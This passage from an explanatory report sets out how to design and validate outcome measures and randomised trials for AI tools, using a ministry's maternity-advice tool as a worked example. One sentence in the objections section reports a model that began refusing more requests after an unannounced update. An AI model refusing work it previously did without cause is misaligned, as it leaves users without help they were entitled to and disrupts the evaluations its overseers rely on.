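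Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing whom to ask. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives at firms of different sizes and industries in four countries. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Answers from a representative sample can still be inaccurate, because executives may not know how much time AI saves their staff or adds to their work.

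People can also misjudge their own work. METR's developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) compares survey answers from 25,000 Danish workers with official records of their pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their time on average, but the records showed no effect on earnings or hours, and the confidence intervals ruled out effects larger than 1%. The workers may have saved the time and used it for other tasks, which these records wouldn't show. Researchers would need to measure what the workers produced to find out. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so later tools may save more time.

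### Choosing between the four sources

| Source | Main risk of bias | Speed | Cost | Ability to detect rare harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury and incident records | The comparison group faces different conditions | Days for one incident, often years for a rate | Low if reporting is compulsory, though cleaning the data takes work | Good, if someone has to report every case |
| Staged rollout | Managers choose who goes first | Months | Low if output is already on record | Poor, since the comparison ends when everyone has the tool |
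| Logs and A/B tests | Behaviour stands in for benefit | Days to weeks | Low for each extra user | Poor, unless the log connects to later events |
| Surveys | Who answers, and what they misjudge | Weeks | Low, but higher for a representative sample | Poor, since those worst harmed may not answer |

Rare harm is difficult to detect, even for companies with huge numbers of users. Suppose a new version of an advice tool doubles the rate of serious harm from one user in 10,000 to two. An A/B test would need about 235,000 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, and the company would have to learn of each case. A clinic's log would show that a woman with a headache received a reassuring answer and that the nurse closed the tool, but her later admission to hospital would be in the hospital's records.

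## How to design and validate an outcome measure

Suppose a health ministry has to decide whether to give the clinic's advice tool to every maternity nurse in the country. The tool scores well on the stored complaints and the nurses like it, but the ministry wants to know whether it will make pregnant women healthier.

### Starting from the decision

The ministry wants to help pregnant women, so its main outcome should be something that happens to them. Nurses' time counts as a cost. Suppose the tool costs $2 per visit, including training, and the ministry would pay up to $400 to prevent one serious complication. The tool is worth buying if it prevents at least 2/400 = 0.005 complications per visit, or five per 1,000 visits.

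The ministry should write this figure down before it sees any results, or it may settle for whatever improvement it finds. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends that researchers name one main outcome in advance, choose it to suit the decision, and state the smallest effect that would matter in practice.

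### From a loose idea to a number

"Safer care in pregnancy" is too vague to measure directly. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a four-level method from the social sciences for making such ideas precise. The table applies it to the ministry's problem.

| Level | In the ministry's evaluation |
|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people might mean | Safer care in pregnancy |
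| Systematised concept: an exact definition | Fewer women have a serious complication within 14 days of bringing a complaint to a nurse |
| Instruments: the means of applying the definition | A list of complications that count, a phone script, a form for copying hospital records, and rules for the two doctors who judge each case |
| Measurements: the resulting numbers | A 1 or 0 for each woman, and the share of 1s in each group |

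People can argue about the definition without knowing anything about the instruments. A mother might object that it leaves out an unnecessary 40-kilometre trip to hospital, and the ministry could then count needless referrals as a second outcome. If two doctors read the same hospital record differently, the form or the rules need revising, though the definition may be fine.

Wallach and colleagues expect evaluators to revise earlier steps. Suppose the ministry first counts only preventable complications, but the doctors in a pilot can't agree on which ones were preventable. It could count all serious complications instead, which would make the measure more reliable but less responsive. If only half of all complications are preventable, the tool has to prevent half of the preventable ones to reduce the total by a quarter.

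The ministry also has to decide which women to include. If it followed only those who came back to the clinic, a tool that drove worried women away could appear to improve women's health.

### Choosing the comparison

The ministry could compare nurses who use the tool, nurses who don't, and the tool alone. It needs the first two to decide whether to give its nurses the tool. The third matters only if the ministry might replace the nurses with, say, an automated helpline.

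Comparing the quality of decisions is harder than it looks. If a nurse sends a woman to hospital, nobody can observe what would have happened had she gone home, so nobody knows whether the referral was necessary. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that random assignment gets around part of it. Suppose chance decides which women see a nurse with the tool, with these results:

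| Per 1,000 women | Nurse alone | Nurse with tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent home, then had a complication | 12 | 7 | −5 |
| Sent home, no complication | 788 | 773 | −15 |
| Referred to hospital | 200 | 220 | +20 |

Because of random assignment, both groups should contain about the same number of women who would be fine at home. Nurses with the tool sent home 15 fewer of these women, so they must have referred about 15 more who didn't need a referral. The ministry can work this out without knowing which referrals were unnecessary.

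If a needless referral is $\ell$ times as bad as a missed case, the tool changes the total harm from wrong decisions, per woman, by

$$-0.005 + 0.015\,\ell$$

The tool therefore improves decisions only if a needless referral is less than a third as bad as a missed case.

This calculation assumes that the tool affects a woman's health only through the decision to refer her. The result would be wrong if the tool also led nurses to give better medicine or warn women which symptoms to watch for. The method also assumes that advice about one woman doesn't affect the care of the next. Nurses can learn from the tool, so the ministry should assign it at random to nurses, as Penda's trial did, and not to individual patients.

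Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether to release each arrested person without a deposit or require cash bail, and saw an algorithm's recommendation in a random half of cases. In the 1,891 first-arrest cases analysed so far, the recommendations didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions. The judge went against them in just over 30% of cases.

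The algorithm never made decisions alone in this trial, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. It would still clearly have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. The judge was preferable if an unnecessary bail requirement was at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who went on to commit a new crime. For lower ratios, the researchers couldn't tell which was better. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method.

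They also tested Llama 3 on the same cases afterward, using settings meant to produce the same answer every time. If the ministry did this with a tool whose advice varies, it would need several replies for each woman, because a single reply would show only what the tool advised in that run.

### Testing the measure

Before the trial, two doctors should judge the same set of records separately. The percentage of cases on which they agree is a poor measure of reliability when complications are rare, because two doctors who each picked 2% of women at random would still agree 96% of the time. The ministry needs a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, such as the intraclass correlation. Kelly and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 0.70 for human graders. The doctors who rated Penda's notes in 2025 agreed far less than that.

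Doctors can also agree and both be wrong, for example by counting planned hospital stays as emergencies. False alarms increase the number of patients a trial needs, especially when the outcome is rare. Suppose the real complication rates are 2.0% without the tool and 1.5% with it. If the doctors miss one complication in ten, the trial needs about 12,000 women per group instead of 10,800. If they also wrongly count 1% of healthy women, it needs about 19,800.

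The ministry can check that the measure is stable by mixing some old records in with the new ones a month later and seeing whether the doctors reach the same verdicts on the old ones as before. If the doctors' standards drift while most of one group's records arrive late, the drift could look like an effect of the tool.

The measure should also detect differences that matter. If one district had no ambulance for two months, its complication rate probably rose, and a good measure should show that increase. Ratings of helpfulness can fail to do this. The health workers in the Nigerian study said the model had improved care in 95% of cases, which left almost no room for a better model to score higher.

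Finally, the measure should agree with later outcomes. Even a complication within 14 days is an early measure, because the ministry also cares about the health of mothers and babies after birth. The ministry could follow some of the women until six weeks after birth and check whether the tool's effect on early complications matches its effect on their later health.

### When an early measure can replace a later one

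The ministry can't run a large trial every time the developer updates the tool. It wants a surrogate, an early or cheap measure to use in place of complications, and considers measuring how often nurses check blood pressure.

Suppose nurses now check half the women who bring a complaint. Complications follow for 1.5% of the women they check and 2.5% of the others, or 2.0% overall. With the tool, nurses check 90%. If both rates stay the same, the overall rate should fall to

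$$0.9 \times 1.5\% + 0.1 \times 2.5\% = 1.6\%$$

But the true effect could be zero. Careful nurses may check blood pressure more often and also notice other danger signs, so their patients would do better even without the check. A prompt that makes a hurried nurse take a reading doesn't make her careful in other ways, and she may do nothing about a high reading. Even a real correlation between checks and complications can therefore be weak evidence of what happens when a tool increases checks.

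In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a valid surrogate has to do. According to *Informed decision-making*, he wanted a test for an effect on the surrogate to be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome as well. His main criterion is that once we know the surrogate, knowing who got the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome. In symbols,

$$Y \perp W \mid S, X$$

where $Y$ is the later outcome, $W$ is 1 for women whose nurse has the tool and 0 for the rest, $S$ is the surrogate and $X$ is what was known about each woman beforehand. Among similar women who had the same blood pressure check, complications would have to be equally common with and without the tool. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*,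 a checklist for medical trials, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

A combination of early measures may come closer than any single one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use old records to predict the later outcome from several early measures:

$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid S=s,\ X=x\right]$$

They then calculate this prediction for everyone in a new trial. The difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimated effect on the later outcome. The blood pressure calculation is a simple version with one early measure, and it gives an estimated fall of 0.4 percentage points. The method needs three assumptions.

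| Assumption | Meaning | How it could fail for the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | Chance decides who gets the tool, or recorded differences between people account for who gets it | Managers give the tool to their best nurses |
| Surrogacy | The early measures meet Prentice's criterion | The tool also wrongly reassures some women |
| Comparability | The same early results predict the same later outcome in the old records and in the trial | In the old records, careful nurses chose to check; now a prompt makes everyone check |

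Athey and colleagues illustrate the danger with clicks on advertisements. If people who click on informative adverts often buy the product, clicks will predict sales. But a misleading advert can attract more clicks without selling anything. Adding the time people spend on the website to the measure would reduce the error. The ministry could likewise add what the nurse did about a high reading and whether the woman reached hospital.

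Adding more early measures, or surrogates, may not be enough to estimate a treatment's effect on a later outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that even if the surrogates carry the whole effect, an unrecorded factor that influences both them and the later outcome can invalidate the estimate. In the worst case, the surrogate improves while the outcome gets worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes an extension for such unrecorded factors.

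The ministry also can't test these assumptions if the trial records only early results and the old records don't show who had the tool. It needs at least one study that follows people long enough to measure both early results and long-term outcomes. Athey and colleagues had such data for a job-training programme in California. They combined six quarters of results from Riverside with records from three other places, and their estimates were close to the programme's actual effects over nine years. But all four places ran the same programme, so comparability is more plausible there than it would be for a new AI tool. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that a surrogate index using the first month of data matched the measured effect on 18-month revenue.

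### What online companies have learned about early results

Online companies have more experience with this problem than most, because they run thousands of short experiments but care about results months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed that early and late effects usually point in the same direction. In 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

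That is encouraging for a company that measures the same thing twice. It is weaker support for using blood pressure checks to predict complications, because the two are different kinds of measure. Agreement on the direction of the effect also wouldn't be enough for the ministry, which needs to know whether the tool prevents five complications per 1,000 or only one.

Reversals do happen, especially when a change affects quality. When Facebook sent people only the more relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, users worked harder on their searches but gradually came back less often. An AI company that counted messages could mistake a worse model for a better one, since a bad answer can also lead to more messages.

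Comparing early and late effects across many past experiments helps, but it can mislead. If one group contains more active users by chance, both its early and late results will look better. Sigerson and colleagues point out that this produces a correlation between early and late effects even across fake experiments in which nothing changed. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random and take the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other. Past experiments may also be unrepresentative, because companies tend to stop the obviously bad ones early. The workshop concluded that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment.

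The ministry could therefore use an index of early measures to reject bad updates quickly, but only after checking that index against complications in a trial of this tool.

### How a trial handles varying replies

A trial averages out chance variation in the tool's replies, as repeated runs do for a benchmark. It does this without repeating any visits, because each nurse gets a new reply for each woman. The difference between the groups averages over the women, the nurses and the replies together.

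This variation needs no separate allowance in the sample size. Suppose $q$ is the chance of a complication for a particular woman after a particular reply, and $p$ is the average of $q$. The variance of the yes-or-no outcome is

$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}\left[q(1-q)\right]$$

Some of the differences in $q$ come from the replies, but the total depends only on $p$, so it is the same whether the tool gives every woman consistent advice or its advice varies from run to run. However, the women's outcomes are no longer independent if an update alters every reply in the same week, or if one bad reply makes a nurse avoid the tool for a month.

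The trial also can't show whether complications followed unlucky replies or difficult cases. The ministry could find out by running each stored message through the tool several times. Repeated sampling might have helped if the replies before a complication were usually good and only occasionally bad, but not if they were always bad.

A trial may miss rare bad replies. A reply that occurs once in 10,000 visits has a 63% chance of not appearing in 4,693 visits, the number of patients in the AI group whose outcomes Penda's trial recorded. As with crash-free miles, if none of $n$ patients suffers a particular harm, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about $3/n$, or 1 in 1,560 for 4,693 patients. Independent reviewers linked none of the trial's serious adverse events to the tool, but this result is compatible with 64 such events a year in a country with 100,000 annual visits.

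Replaying the messages helps here too, because twenty replies to each of the 4,693 messages would give almost 94,000 chances to find a dangerous reply, at no risk to anyone. But the replies would cover only those 4,693 situations, and a grader that wrongly flagged 1% of safe replies would produce more than 900 false alarms for doctors to check. The replay would also still be a model-level test, since no nurse would be there to catch a bad reply or act on it.

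### How many people the trial needs

For two groups of equal size with complication rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of women in each group is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the two $z$ values add up to 2.8. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the smallest that would justify buying the tool, takes about 10,800 women per group.

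That figure is correct only if the women's outcomes are independent, but women who see the same nurse are all affected by her strengths and weaknesses. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample size by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of women per nurse and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, here the share of variation in outcomes that comes from differences between nurses. With 90 women per nurse and a correlation of only 0.01, the sample has to be 1.89 times as large.

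| Fall in complications | Women per group if independent | With 90 women per nurse | Nurses per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 4,400 | 49 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 20,400 | 227 |
| 2.0% to 1.75% | 46,200 | 87,300 | 970 |

The trial size in the first row is close to that of Penda's trial, which was designed to detect the same fall. Each time the difference is halved, the trial needs to be more than four times as large.

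The intraclass correlation affects the required sample size as much as the rates do. If it were 0.05, the trial in the second row would need about 58,800 women per group. Using more nurses with fewer patients each reduces the sample size. With 30 women per nurse and a correlation of 0.01, the ministry would need only 13,900 women per group but about 465 nurses.

The trial could also enrol only women at high risk, but the result would then apply only to them. Before allowing for women who share a nurse, it would need about 2,600 women per group to detect a fall from 8% to 6%, which is also a relative reduction of a quarter.

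Even the trial with 20,400 women per group might not settle the decision. If the measured reduction were exactly five complications per 1,000 women, the 95% interval would run from about 1.5 to 8.5. The ministry could be fairly confident that the tool helps, but preventing one complication could cost from $235 to about $1,300.

### Guidelines and practitioners' experience

Kelly and colleagues offer 33 guidelines for trials of AI. Besides the advice on outcomes and graders, they recommend giving the comparison group the same software with the AI switched off, so that the effect of a better screen layout isn't mistaken for a benefit of AI. They also recommend checking for harms that build up slowly, such as loss of skill. The ministry could test for loss of skill by measuring how well nurses spot danger signs on days when the tool is unavailable.

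One proposal is to call a new finding strong only if $p$ is below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05. The ministry would then need about 34,600 women per group instead of 20,400, though the proposal allows a looser threshold for large trials registered in advance.

Kelly and colleagues' default for planning is an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which suits test scores better than rare harms. A fall in complications from 2.0% to 1.5% is only about 0.04 standard deviations. A trial planned to detect an effect of 0.3 would have about 300 women per group, with only about six complications in the group without the tool. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following their guidelines produces better research.

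Actual trials are often small. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on 2025 interviews with 16 practitioners about 16 uplift studies. The median study had 110 participants. With two equal groups, a study of that size can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. Most of the practitioners worked in the United States and only one worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how companies run their own studies.

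The practitioners described nine kinds of difficulty. Several are familiar from other trials, but AI makes some of them worse.

### Objections to measuring outcomes

**Models change during a trial.** One practitioner found that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an unannounced update, and the earlier version was no longer available. Paskov and colleagues consider this the difficulty most specific to AI. The simplest solution is a contract that keeps the version fixed. If the provider won't agree, the ministry can log the version behind each reply and make sure updates reach all the nurses with the tool at the same time. The trial then measures the effect of a changing product, which is what the ministry would be buying. When a new version arrives later, the ministry can run the stored messages through it. The old result is probably still a good guide if the advice on whether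 to refer changes for 1% of women, but the ministry needs new evidence if it changes for 30%.

**The comparison group uses AI anyway.** Nurses in the comparison group can open a chatbot on their phones, whereas patients in a drug trial can't easily get the drug elsewhere. Suppose 80% of nurses given the tool use it, and 30% of nurses in the comparison group use something equally good. The measured effect will be half as large as it would be if everyone in the first group used AI and nobody in the second did, and the trial will need about four times as many participants to detect it.

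Whether this is a problem depends on the question. The ministry wants to know what the tool adds to what nurses would do without it, including using their phones, so it should let the comparison group work as usual and record what they use. A study of whether AI makes a dangerous task possible needs a comparison group with no access to AI. For that, practitioners suggest using restricted laptops, scheduling the two groups separately, and letting participants admit afterwards, without penalty, that they broke the rules.

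**Trials are slow and expensive.** If following each woman costs $10, a trial with 40,800 women costs $408,000. In a country with a million visits a year, the tool would cost $2 million a year, so the trial could pay for itself by preventing one bad purchase. A staged rollout can be cheaper still. A ministry can rarely equip every clinic at once, so it can randomize the order and use existing hospital records. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that researchers make too little use of such rollouts. For a small product with little money at stake, though, a trial may be too slow and expensive, and a good process measure may be all its maker can afford.

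**People can game outcome measures as well as benchmarks.** One expert at the workshop on online platforms warned that a company could raise the number of users active after seven days by notifying them every seventh day, without making them more likely to stay. If the ministry paid the tool's developer for each emergency admission avoided, the developer would profit from advice that kept women at home. Deaths and stillbirths are harder to hide, especially if people with no stake in the result contact every woman. The Center for Global Development recommends standard assessments or official records for similar reasons. These precautions reduce the pressure to manipulate a measure but can't remove it.

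**Some uses are too dangerous to try.** Researchers can't ask participants to make a biological weapon, and they can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals as stand-ins and give them harmless tasks that need similar skills. Each study also covers only a few of the ways to do harm, and as one practitioner pointed out, finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. The objection therefore largely holds here. Trials can inform a judgement about such risks, but that judgement has to rely more on model-level tests and expert assessment than it would for a clinic's advice tool.

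### Whether to measure impact early or late

IDinsight favours an early impact evaluation and the Center for Global Development puts it last in its sequence, but both want to see early changes in users before anyone runs one.

The best argument for running an impact evaluation early is that it makes later A/B tests more informative. A team that measures both its proxies and the final outcome in its first impact evaluation can check whether they are correlated. IDinsight would even add the gains from later A/B tests to the first estimate of impact, but admits that this relies on strong assumptions.

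An early evaluation can also underestimate a product that people haven't yet learned to use. If a trial at Penda had ended before the coaching and technical improvements, the clinics might have given up on the tool because of the results.

When to run a full trial depends partly on how common the outcome is. A tutoring company can detect a gain of 0.2 standard deviations in test scores with about 400 students per group, if the students are independent, so it has little reason to wait and can repeat the trial. The ministry needs more than 40,000 women and probably can't run its trial twice. It could first introduce the tool at a few dozen clinics in random order, recording both blood pressure checks and complications, and wait to run the full trial until it has a version that nurses have learned to use.
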